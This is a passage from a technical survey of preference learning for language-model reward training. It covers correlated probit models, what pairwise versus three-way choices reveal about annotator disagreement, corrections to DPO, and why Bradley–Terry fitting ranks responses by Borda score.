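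A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better as $n$ grows or $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Imagine two models that differ only in the covariance between two responses. Only menus that contain both responses help tell the models apart, and it takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ such menus. Every pair of responses must therefore appear together about that often. A menu of three contains only three pairs, so the total number of menus is again of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$.

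The dependence on $\gamma$ is much worse, since halving the probability of the rarest ranking multiplies the bound by about 17 million. Even in the best case, where all six rankings are equally common, $\gamma^{-24}$ is about 5 × 10¹⁸. The lower bound doesn't show that this dependence is unavoidable, and the researchers trained each probit model in their experiments on about nine million sampled choices. But there is a real difficulty when nearly everyone thinks one response is worse than the other two, because very few annotators then hold the rankings needed to learn how its utility is correlated with the utilities of the other two.

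### What depends on the normal distribution

Under correlated probit, choices from three responses determine the choices from any larger menu. This isn't true of random utility models in general. Suppose there are four responses, a, b, c and d, and every order of a, b and c is equally common. In one population, a quarter of annotators rank d first and the rest rank it third. In another, a quarter rank d last and the rest rank it second. Both populations make the same choices from every pair and every set of three, with d getting 50% against any one rival and 25% against any two. With all four on the menu, 25% of the first population choose d and nobody in the second does. Correlated probit can fit the choices from pairs and sets of three perfectly, but it predicts that 12.5% of each population will choose d from all four.

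Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, in *Tight Bounds for Learning RUMs from Small Slates* (2024), worked out how large the menus must be if we assume nothing about the distribution of utilities. To predict choices from all menus of up to $n$ responses within a small constant error, we need to know the choices from menus of size proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, and those are enough. A response wins a large menu only if it beats every rival on it, and a weighted sum of its chances of winning smaller menus approximates the chance of this. If the menus are much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, there are populations for which we can't tell whether a response would win nearly always or almost never on the full menu. This is a worst case, and real tastes are probably easier to learn, but it shows how much learning from small menus depends on assuming that utilities are normally distributed.

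According to *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026), Peter Fishburn showed in 1998 that even choices from every possible menu may not reveal the distribution over rankings. For example, one population may be evenly divided between a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and b ≻ a ≻ d ≻ c, and another between a ≻ b ≻ d ≻ c and b ≻ a ≻ c ≻ d. Both populations have the same choice shares on every menu. But in the first, people who prefer a to b also prefer c to d, while in the second they prefer d to c. Someone who wants to predict individual preferences needs to know which population they are dealing with.

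Another way to limit the possibilities is to replace the normal distribution with a few types of annotator. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) proves that choices identify the scores of two types except on a negligible set of parameters. This result leaves open the case where the size of each type is also unknown, and whether an efficient method could learn any such mixture from small menus alone.

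### Simulations, sushi and films

To test whether learning correlations improves predictions, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six items from each person, revealed how the person ranked four of them, and predicted which of the other two they would prefer. Of the two models, only correlated probit can use the revealed ranking. The median accuracies on simulated populations were:

| Simulated population | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from triples |
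|---|---|---|---|
| Equal means, independent utilities | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal means, strong correlations | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Equal means, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Different means, independent utilities | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Different means, strong correlations | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Different means, random correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |

When the means are equal and the correlations are strong, pairs are useless and triples raise accuracy to 79%, as the theory predicts. But when the means differ, probit fitted to pairs does as well as probit fitted to triples in one case and nearly as well in the other. By the theorem, pairs can't determine the parameters exactly, but they can still rule out most of the wrong values, and a slightly wrong model can predict well. When the utilities are independent, fitting probit to pairs can make predictions worse, because the fitted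 model includes correlations that don't exist, and its accuracy falls below that of logit.

The researchers ran 16 comparisons on real data (sushi rankings, joke ratings, and film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens), using different subsets and ways of describing the items. In 14 of them, probit fitted to triples and logit had the same median accuracy to the nearest percentage point. Probit fitted to triples was ahead by 68% to 66% on the sushi data in which everyone ranked every item, and a point behind on one set of films. The researchers describe it as a great improvement over probit fitted to pairs, but probit fitted to pairs did worse than logit in all 16 comparisons, by one to five points. Someone who has only anonymous pairs and a short list of items would do better to use logit.

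They attribute the small gain over logit to strong mean effects (some items are more popular than others). There may also have been little left to predict, since on the full sushi rankings, a method that looks up the choices of similar people in the training data also got 68%.

The estimated correlations look sensible. *The Fellowship of the Ring* and *The Two Towers* have a correlation of 0.66, while *Independence Day* and *Lost in Translation* have one of −0.45. Each person's average is subtracted first, so the negative figure means that people who like one of the films more than usual tend to like the other less than usual.

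The researchers constructed each choice among three items from rankings and ratings, breaking ties at random. Nobody in these experiments chose from a menu of three. The data therefore can't contain decoy effects or any other influence of the menu, and the experiments can't show whether people would have made the same choices if they had seen three items at once.

### Why the best pair may leave out the favourite

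Correlations matter more when the task is to choose a set of items and let people pick from it. The value of the set to one person is the utility of their favourite item in it. For two responses with normally distributed utilities, the average value is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U(a), U(b))\big] = m_a\,\Phi(t) + m_b\,\Phi(-t) + \frac{d_{ab}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-t^2/2}, \qquad t = \frac{m_a - m_b}{d_{ab}}.$$

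The last term is larger when people disagree more about which of the two is better. Suppose A and its near-copy A′ each have a mean utility of 1, C has a mean utility of 0.8, and all three utilities have a variance of 1. The correlation is 0.9 between A and A′ and −0.5 between A and C.

| Set offered | Value if we assume independence | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| A and C | 1.47 | 1.60 |

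A model that assumes independent utilities recommends the two most popular responses, although the second adds little for anyone who has already seen the first.

On the sushi data, too, fatty tuna was the best single item to offer under every model, but the best menu of two differed. Under logit, it was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna. Under probit fitted to pairs, it was eel and fatty tuna. Under probit fitted to triples, it was ordinary tuna and sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate and which appeals most to those who don't care for tuna. For menus of two and three, the researchers report that more people in the test data found their preferred sushi on the menu chosen using probit fitted to triples. This doesn't prove that average utility rose, because nobody measured how much people minded getting their second choice. But the choice of model changed the menu, even though accuracy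 on this data improved by only two points.

The same choice arises when an application shows users several draft answers. If it shows only one, the correlations help mainly when it also has some information about the user's earlier choices.

### From a fixed menu to language models

Everyone in the sushi data ranked the same items, but with a language model, each prompt has its own responses, most of which will never appear again. Estimating a separate covariance matrix for every prompt would take far too many annotators. With ten annotators on a prompt, a best-of-three share of about a third has a standard error of 15 percentage points, which corresponds to 54 degrees in the triangle.

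The covariances would therefore have to come from a model that works across prompts. One possibility starts from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model in which the utility of a response is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. If the weights vary between annotators with covariance matrix $\Omega$, and $f(x,y)$ is the embedding of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then

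$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(U(y), U(z)\big) = f(x,y)^{\top}\, \Omega\, f(x,z).$$

This gives a covariance for any two responses, including ones that nobody has compared. It also largely removes the duplicate problem, since close paraphrases have similar embeddings. But it works only if the embeddings capture what people disagree about. Two answers that give opposite advice in nearly the same words may also have similar embeddings, in which case the model would wrongly predict that the same people like both. $\Omega$ also has many entries to learn, about 500,000 separate ones for an embedding of 1,000 numbers.

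Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tried text embeddings on the film data. Probit fitted to triples was no more accurate than logit in any of the six comparisons, and on MovieLens it usually did slightly worse with embeddings than with separate parameters for each film. The task was also easier than reward modeling for language models, because the researchers tested on new people but used the same films as in training. A reward model must score responses that weren't in its training data. None of their datasets contains responses from a language model.

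Using embeddings also changes what can be learned from pairs. The theorem about pairs allows any covariance between any two responses, but in the formula above, the same $\Omega$ applies to every prompt. Suppose two pairs each have an average utility gap of 0.5. One pair differs only in clarity and splits 80/20. The other also differs in bluntness and splits 60/40. In the model, disagreement about bluntness can explain the more even split, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 for the utility difference in that pair and 0.6 in the other. With enough varied pairs, the model could in principle estimate all of $\Omega$ without any three-way choices, provided the average weights are not all zero. However, annotators might instead find the second pair harder to judge, and their mistakes would produce the same split.

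## What must each annotator be asked to reveal how people differ?

One anonymous answer per person isn't enough to separate noise from lasting differences in taste. If annotators split 50/50 between two responses, they may all be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. If asked again, indifferent people would repeat their first answer half the time, while people with fixed preferences would repeat it every time.

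Uneven splits can also hide indifference, and Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much. For example, a 70/30 split could come from a population in which up to 60% have no preference and the other 40% all prefer the first response.

### Aims that depend on the spread

Halpern and colleagues give an example in which this ambiguity matters. Response A is worth 2 to every annotator, while response B is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Comparisons between A and B split 50/50, but several reasonable objectives favour A:

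| Objective | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 2 | 2 |
| Average minus half the standard deviation | 2 | 1.5 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 1 |
| Product of the two groups' utilities (Nash welfare) | 4 | 3 |

If B were worth 2 to everyone, the comparisons would still split 50/50, but A and B would tie on every objective. A developer who has only the comparisons can't tell whether choosing B would leave half the annotators worse off.

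Nash welfare needs more information than the spread of preferences. If the annotators who prefer A valued every response 10 points more, they would make the same choices, but the products would become 24 for A (2 × 12) and 33 for B (3 × 11). Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities, such as the average, avoid this problem. Any other objective needs a rule for setting the zero point of each person's utility.

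### Why anonymous comparisons don't reveal the average

Shirali and colleagues assume several types of annotator, each following a Bradley–Terry model with its own rewards. Two such populations can produce the same comparisons even though their average preferences point in opposite directions:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Everyone prefers A by 0.35 | 80% prefer A by 1, 20% prefer B by 5 |
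| A's share of comparisons | 59% | 59% |
| A's average advantage | 0.35 | −0.2 |

This happens because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Someone who prefers B by 3 already chooses it 95% of the time, and a gap of 5 raises that only to 99%. The stronger preference barely changes the comparisons, but it changes the average a lot.

Shirali and colleagues prove that with at least two types and two responses, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which response has the higher average reward. The proof allows any distribution of tastes, so an assumption about the distribution can make learning possible. For instance, if utility differences are spread symmetrically around their average, the majority prefers the response with the higher average. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relies on symmetry in a method designed to stop weak preferences from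 having too much influence. In the second population above, utility differences are not symmetric, and the majority prefers the response with the lower average.

### Linking two answers from one person

Shirali and colleagues also propose a correction to DPO. Write $\Delta$ for one annotator's utility difference between two responses and $\bar\Delta$ for its average over annotators. The share of annotators who choose the first response is approximately

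$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta).$$

Ordinary DPO uses only the first term. Suppose half the annotators prefer a response by 2 and the other half are indifferent, so the average difference is 1. The first term predicts that the response wins 73% of comparisons, but it actually wins 69%, so DPO would infer an average difference of only 0.8. Adding the second term brings the prediction to 69%.

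The correction requires the variance of $\Delta$. A second theorem shows that no method that works by minimising an average loss over the data, as nearly all practical training does, can estimate this variance consistently from anonymous labels. But two answers from the same person are enough for an approximation:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) \approx \frac{J - p^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2},$$

where $p$ is the share of annotators who choose the first response and $J$ is the share who would choose it twice in a row. In the example, $J$ is 51.3% and $p^2$ is 47.7%, which gives a variance of 0.94. The true value is 1.

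No annotator has to answer the same question twice. A model trained on pairs of labels from the same annotator, which can be about different prompts, is used to predict $J$. The method therefore needs very little information about annotators, but it depends on how well this model generalises to a repeated question.

In a simulation with three types of annotator, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while corrected DPO favoured the responses with the highest average reward. Making the correction stronger than in the theory worked even better, which suggests that the approximation is rough.

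If every type of annotator answers every question, training can find the policy with the best average reward without approximation. The method uses only the questions on which all types agree. If $\Delta$ is a type's reward for the first response minus its reward for the second, the chance that everyone chooses the first is the product of $\sigma(\Delta)$ over the types, and the chance that everyone chooses the second is the product of $\sigma(-\Delta)$. The ratio of the first product to the second is $e$ raised to the sum of the differences, and that sum is the average difference times the number of types.

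Ignoring every question on which annotators disagree wastes a lot of data. If ten types are all indifferent between two responses, all ten agree on only one question in 512 on average. Yet Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must ignore every question with disagreement.

They also tried this method on Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length text. It raised the reward model's accuracy in ordering test pairs by average reward from 89.6% to 93.9%, and DPO's from 67.4% to 71.7%. But for each pair they drew new labels until all three types agreed, so the method used far more labels than the standard one. They suggest that training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical.

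### Estimating the spread from anonymous labels

**Distributional preference learning** tries to estimate the spread of utilities without knowing who gave which label. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, designed it for "hidden context", which is anything that affects annotators' judgements but is missing from the data, such as who they are or which criterion they applied. The reward model gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score, and in one version this is a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. To predict how likely one response is to beat another, the model calculates the probability that a random draw from the first response's distribution is higher than an independent draw from the second's.

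The impossibility result for the variance still applies here. As with correlated probit, responses with equal means always split 50/50, so the split can't distinguish indifferent annotators from strongly divided ones. Comparisons with other responses help only if the model's assumptions are right. Suppose A wins 60% of comparisons against a weak response and 40% against a strong one, while B wins 90% and 10%. The model can fit these results by giving A a wider spread than B, but annotators might just find A harder to judge. The draws are also independent, so the model leaves out any tendency for the same people to like both responses.

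Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when the method recovers the true distribution of utilities. They recommend it for detecting hidden context and for training a policy to avoid responses with a risk of low utility. The first use seems safer, because a warning that people may be divided over a response can be useful even if the estimated variance is wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues' mean-and-variance models, described earlier, did somewhat better than chance at recognising pairs on which annotators disagreed.

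### Preferences over three responses

A person who picks A as the best of three responses shows that they prefer it to both B and C. One such choice therefore links two comparisons by the same person, which is also why best-of-three choices can reveal the correlations in a probit model.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) prove a similar result in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* for a model in which utilities are weighted sums of known features and choices follow the logit formula. Pairwise comparisons can't identify how the weights vary between people, even with infinitely many annotators, but rankings of three or more responses can, including incomplete rankings.

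They also developed EM-DPO, a version of DPO based on expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden groups. EM-DPO assumes a fixed number of annotator types and trains one policy for each. It first estimates the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well that type's policy predicts their choices. It then retrains each policy with the DPO loss, giving more weight to annotators who are more likely to belong to that policy's type, and repeats both steps.

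Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and their policies give a certain kind of choice probabilities of 80% and 30%. An annotator who makes one such choice has a 73% chance of belonging to the first type. An annotator who makes three has a 95% chance. The algorithm therefore sorts people much better when each choice is labeled with the annotator who made it.

The theorem shows that rankings of three responses contain enough information, but the algorithm may still not find the right types, because expectation–maximisation can get stuck at a solution that isn't the best one. Shirali and colleagues, discussing an earlier version of the paper, object that the method is complex and lacks guarantees. The method also requires training several language models. To get back to a single policy, the researchers add a step that, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*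 (2025), minimises the largest regret of any group.

"Ternary" describes two kinds of preference data in this literature, and neither can replace the other. Chidambaram and colleagues use it for preferences over three responses. In *TODO*, a method for training on ties, and in Saravanan and colleagues' paper, it refers to three possible answers to a question about two responses: the first, the second or neither.

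### Two different questions

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) also assume that an annotator's utility for a response is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's embedding. They represent each annotator's weights as an arrow of length one that points towards the kind of response that person likes. They assume that the developer can find pairs of responses whose embeddings differ in any chosen direction.

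Under these assumptions, one comparison per person is enough to find the average utility of every response. If we asked one person about many random directions and averaged the directions they chose, the parts perpendicular to the arrow representing their utilities would cancel out, and the average would point along that arrow. Because everyone's arrow has the same length, we can instead ask each person one random question and average over the population to recover the average arrow.

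This doesn't contradict Shirali and colleagues' theorem, because giving every arrow the same length rules out people who care more about everything than others do. Someone who feels strongly about politeness must then care less about other qualities, and their answers to other questions can show that. In the basic model people choose without error, so their choices can't reveal how strongly they feel overall. Treating everyone's overall strength of feeling as equal is a decision about how much each person's preferences count, and no data can confirm it.

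One comparison per person still doesn't reveal the spread of tastes. It shows how many more people hold a given taste than hold its exact opposite, so two opposed groups of equal size cancel out. For example, if half of one population likes polite responses and half likes blunt ones, these comparisons can't distinguish it from a population in which half likes long responses and half likes short ones.

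| | Divided over politeness | Divided over length |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and long, or blunt and short? | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Polite and short, or blunt and long? | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| People who choose the polite response both times | 50% | 0% |

Each question alone gives the same result in both populations, but asking each person both questions distinguishes the populations. Ge and colleagues prove that two random comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of tastes, including its variances and covariances. This remains true if people choose with Bradley–Terry noise.

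The number of annotators needed depends on what is being estimated and how many comparisons each person makes. For an embedding of $d$ numbers, the upper bound for the average taste grows in proportion to $d$, and the bound for variances and covariances grows only slightly faster. For fourth moments, which are averages of products of four weights, the bound grows roughly as $d^2$ with four comparisons per person, but as $d^{14}$ with two. A better method might need fewer people, but for now two comparisons per person are practical for learning variances and covariances, not the whole distribution.

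Asking each annotator a single question is also enough to identify the whole distribution if they say whether they *strongly* prefer one response. Some datasets already record this, including MultiPref, which distinguishes slight from significant preferences. However, the theorem assumes that everyone uses the same threshold for a strong preference, and Ge and colleagues have not yet bounded how many annotators this would take. If some people call every preference strong, the method would wrongly count their use of the scale as a difference in taste.

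### Repeating the same question

Asking annotators the same question more than once measures lasting disagreement without any assumption about embeddings. Saravanan and colleagues show that lasting disagreement is twice the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts themselves. When answers split 60/40, two different people disagree 48% of the time. If the same person changes their answer 20% of the time, lasting disagreement is 2 × (0.48 − 0.20) = 0.56. If everyone always repeated their answer, it would be 0.96, the maximum for that split.

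Average utility is harder to learn from repeats. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem for leaderboards, where users compare two language models on a task. Let $p$ be the chance that a particular person chooses A over B. With $d$ answers from each person, the data reveal only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^d$ across people, which are the first $d$ moments of $p$. Under Bradley–Terry with choice sharpness 1, that person's utility difference is

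$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here, $p^k$ is the chance that the annotator chooses A $k$ times in a row, so $d$ answers let us estimate the first $d$ terms. For each $k$ from 1 to $d$, the estimate adds $1/k$ if the first $k$ answers are all A and subtracts $1/k$ if they are all B. For someone who prefers A by 1, the estimate averages 0.46 with one answer, 0.82 with three and 0.99 with ten.

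Strong preferences take more answers to measure. In the earlier population where 80% prefer A by 1 and 20% prefer B by 5, this estimator needs about 39 answers per person before its average correctly ranks B above A. The 20% almost never choose A, so it takes many repeats to distinguish a preference of 5 from one of 3.

Aiyer and Shao assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same known choice sharpness, which limits how extreme the choice probabilities can be. They prove that the number of repeats needed then grows with the logarithm of $1/g$, where $g$ is the smallest gap in average utility that the ranking has to resolve. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Averaging each person's best-fitting utility difference can require far more repeats, in proportion to $1/g^2$.

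Randomly choosing how many repeats to use for each person can also reduce the average number of answers. The method gives more weight to the terms it reaches less often. In one set of simulations, it averaged between 1 and 2.24 answers per person, although a few people still had to answer many times.

The main practical difficulty is that people may remember their first answer, which would make noise look like a firm preference. Existing datasets also have too few votes per person for this method. The January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

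### Letting people say "neither"

Repeating a question can't distinguish people who have no preference from people who have a slight but unreliable one, because both change their answers often. The tie or abstention option mentioned earlier can distinguish them, but it doesn't show whether the people who don't use it have lasting preferences.

Saravanan and colleagues argue that these cases call for different actions. If disagreement is noise, a developer can average it out. Lasting disagreement is a reason to personalise the model, and widespread indifference is a reason to ask more questions or leave the matter open. In their simulations, only combining repeats with abstentions reliably led to the right action. Repeats alone did not distinguish indifference from noise, and abstentions alone did not distinguish lasting disagreement from noise.

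Developers often discard ties because ordinary DPO needs a winner in each pair. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces Bradley–Terry with either of two older models that give ties their own probability. In translation and summarisation, training on ties made ordinary DPO worse but did not harm the versions that model ties. So keeping a "neither" option need not make the training data less useful.

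### Response times

Indifferent people usually take longer to decide than people with strong preferences. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate average utility from a single anonymous answer per person. In their model, the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until the total reaches $b$, and they choose the first option, or $-b$, and they choose the second. The total drifts at a speed $v$ equal to the person's utility for the first option minus their utility for the second. If we ignore response times, the chance of choosing the first option is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is Bradley–Terry with choice sharpness $2b$.

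The average decision time is $b\tanh(bv)/v$. With $b = 1.25$, indifferent people take 1.56 units of time on average, and people with a preference of 3 in either direction take 0.42. When choices split 50/50, decisions therefore take almost four times as long on average if everyone is indifferent as they do if everyone has a preference that strong.

The estimator counts each choice as positive or negative and gives faster answers more weight. At $b = 1.25$, an answer after 0.5 units of time has a weight of 1.70, one after 1 unit has 0.47, and one after 2 units has 0.04. If the model is correct, the average of these weighted choices equals the average utility difference for any distribution of tastes. Researchers can also estimate $b$ from the response times, mainly the fastest ones.

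A test of the method used 13,793 decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The goal was to estimate how much the average person cares about money relative to delay. Accuracy was measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the estimate has exactly the right proportions. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method reached about 0.998, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry without response times. The improvement was consistent, but the standard method was already very close.

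Chatbot responses would be a harder test because reading two long answers can take minutes, so response times may depend more on length and reading speed than on preference. The estimator also assumes that everyone needs the same amount of evidence before choosing, so it would give too little weight to cautious people and too much to careless people who click quickly. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and differences in caution, but they haven't tested the method on language model responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites work that uses weaker assumptions and shows that response times can help recover the order of preferences if the noise is symmetric.

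Recording response times costs almost nothing, but standard preference datasets don't include them. The other options require more from annotators or developers:

| What annotators provide | What it identifies | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous comparison | The share who choose each response; average utility only under extra assumptions, such as symmetry or equal overall strength of feeling | One answer |
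| Two different comparisons | An approximate variance; in the linear model, the whole distribution of tastes | Two answers, with a record that they came from the same person |
| The same comparison $d$ times | Lasting disagreement, and the first $d$ moments of people's choice probabilities | $d$ answers, far enough apart that people don't remember them |
| A ranking of three responses | The distribution of tastes, in linear logit and normal models | A third response to generate and read |
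| A comparison with a strength rating | The whole distribution in the linear model, if everyone uses the scale in the same way | One extra judgement; number of annotators needed unknown |
| A comparison with a "neither" option | The share with no preference | Fewer answers that pick a winner |
| A comparison with its response time | Average utility, if the drift-diffusion model holds | Almost nothing to record, but reading time must be accounted for |
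| One answer from every type of annotator | Average reward | One label per type for each question, and most of the data wasted if types often disagree |

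## Which voting rule does reward training apply?

When annotators disagree, standard reward training ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the share of comparisons it wins against another response drawn at random. This rule follows from the Bradley–Terry loss rather than from a choice by developers, but the way they sample and label pairs can change it.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda score

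Take one prompt with $n$ responses, and let $p(a,b)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $a$ to $b$. Suppose developers compare every pair equally often, collect enough labels to know these shares exactly, and let each response take any score. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{a \neq b} p(a,b)\, \log \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big).$$

Changing $r(a)$ affects only the pairs that contain $a$. For each rival $b$, the derivative has one term from the annotators who chose $a$, which is $-p(a,b)\big(1-\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)$, and one from those who chose $b$, which is $p(b,a)\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$. Since $p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1$, the total is

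$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(a)} = \sum_{b \neq a} \Big[\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) - p(a,b)\Big].$$

At the minimum, every derivative is zero, so the total number of wins the model predicts for each response against its rivals equals its actual total, which is $n-1$ times its Borda score.

We still have to show that more wins mean a higher score. Add ½ to both sides, as if each response also tied with itself. Then

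$$F\big(r(a)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (n-1)\,\mathrm{Borda}(a), \qquad F(t) = \sum_{c} \sigma\big(t - r(c)\big),$$

where the sum covers all $n$ responses. The function $F$ is the same for every response and always increases with $t$, so one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof doesn't assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted rewards are in Borda order whether or not they do. If they do, the Borda order is also the order of the true scores. The equations use only each response's total wins, so two populations with the same Borda scores produce the same reward model, including the sizes of the gaps between rewards, even if annotators disagree about quite different pairs in each.

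Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of wins to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. That early work assumed the formula described the contests correctly. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the link to Borda's rule in nearly its present form. *Distributional Preference Learning* then proved this link for RLHF with hidden context, such as annotators' identities.

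The loss can lack a minimum, for example when everyone prefers one response to all the others. Widening that response's lead then always reduces the loss, so its score grows without limit. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a r(a)^2$. The penalty adds $\lambda t$ to $F(t)$, but $F(t)$ still increases with $t$, so the scores still rank the responses in Borda order.

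The theorem also requires every response to face rivals from the same pool. If developers match responses with close competitors, a response that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong rivals may earn a higher score than one that wins 70% against weak rivals. And real reward models can't give each response whatever score fits best. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward restricted to a weighted sum of fixed features cannot implement the Borda rule.

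DPO follows the same rule. Shirali and colleagues show that ranking responses by the ratio of their new probability to their old one gives the Borda order. The response with the highest Borda score therefore gets the largest proportional increase, but it may still be less probable than a response that the starting model strongly favoured.

### The five annotators again

In the earlier example, three annotators rank A ≻ B ≻ C and two rank B ≻ C ≻ A. A is the Condorcet winner, since it beats each rival by 3 to 2. But B has 7 Borda points, A has 6 and C has 2, so the fit puts B first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the same five rankings, with colours in place of responses.

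The fitted score of B is 0.31 above that of A, and A is 1.24 above C.

| Comparison | Annotators | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 60% | 42.4% |
| A beats C | 60% | 77.6% |
| B beats C | 100% | 82.4% |

The model's win rate is wrong for every pair, but each response's win rates add up to the correct total. A's add up to 1.2 in both columns, and B's to 1.4 (0.4 + 1.0 for the annotators, 0.576 + 0.824 for the model). The model predicts that B beats A 57.6% of the time, although 60% of annotators prefer A.

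If the developers had compared only A and B, A would have led by 0.41. Adding C puts B ahead, even though nobody ranks C first, because everyone prefers B to C but only three in five prefer A to C. If the starting policy gives the three responses equal probability, a policy trained with β = 0.1 produces B about 95% of the time and A less than 5%.

### Who gains from the Borda rule, and who loses

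All five annotators rank B first or second, while two rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. The Borda rule tends to choose compromises and rank divisive responses lower, and its critics say it rewards blandness.

An experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They spread alternatives evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an alternative below 0.8 at its position on the scale. From 0.8 upwards, half the population valued an alternative at twice its position and the other half valued it at zero. The alternative at 1 has an average utility of 1 but a Borda score of only 55%, while the one at 0.79 has an average utility of 0.79 and a Borda score of 89%. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

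The difference arises because a response's Borda score is its average percentile in people's own rankings, so moving from the middle of someone's ranking to the top counts the same whether that person cares a little or a lot. If people's utilities vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, then under a mild condition the Borda order matches the order of average utility. Divisive responses break this assumption because their utilities vary more than those of other responses.

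The advantage of a compromise can also be tiny. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of annotator who judge summaries:

| Summary | First type | Second type | Third type | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

DPO prefers the medium summary, which has the lowest average. But with Bradley–Terry choices, the medium summary beats each of the others only 50.3% of the time, and its fitted lead is 0.013. Even at β = 0.1, this lead multiplies its odds relative to either of the others by 1.14. If annotators always chose the summary they valued more, it would win 67% of the time and lead by 0.69. The advantage of a compromise therefore depends heavily on how consistently people choose.

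Some complaints about Borda apply to majority voting in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training then discourages the chatbot from mentioning the grants, although the information matters greatly to the minority. With only two responses, Borda and majority voting always agree, so changing the voting rule wouldn't help those students. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also lists the erasure of minority preferences among the risks of Borda, but in the five-annotator example Borda gives the minority its favourite.

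One formal argument for Borda is that it is the only rule that satisfies a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition together with Arrow's other conditions, the standard axioms for majority rule and a mild consistency requirement. When a rule orders two alternatives, the weaker condition lets it also use how many others each person places between them, which roughly indicates how strongly that person prefers one to the other. The mathematician Donald Saari has also defended Borda at length, while *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet* answers his objections to majority rule.

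For language models, the number of responses an annotator ranks between two others is a doubtful measure of how strongly the annotator prefers one to the other. If C differs from B in substance, the three annotators who rank B above C show that B is a decent second choice. But if C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, they show only that B is better worded, and B's win over A is hard to defend as a compromise.

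Borda also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of A's three supporters falsely ranked C above B, A would win with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. Under majority comparisons, A's supporters have no need to lie in this example.

The rule combines different criteria as well as different people's preferences. In the HH dataset, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's input doesn't include the criterion used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on pairs with one safe response and one "jailbroken" response, which complies with a harmful request. A model trained only on the helpfulness data scored the jailbroken response higher in 52% of pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness data in 4%, and one trained on both in 25%. The combined model's result is a compromise that nobody specified, but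 many other ways of combining the data would also give an intermediate figure.

### How labels and sampling change the rule

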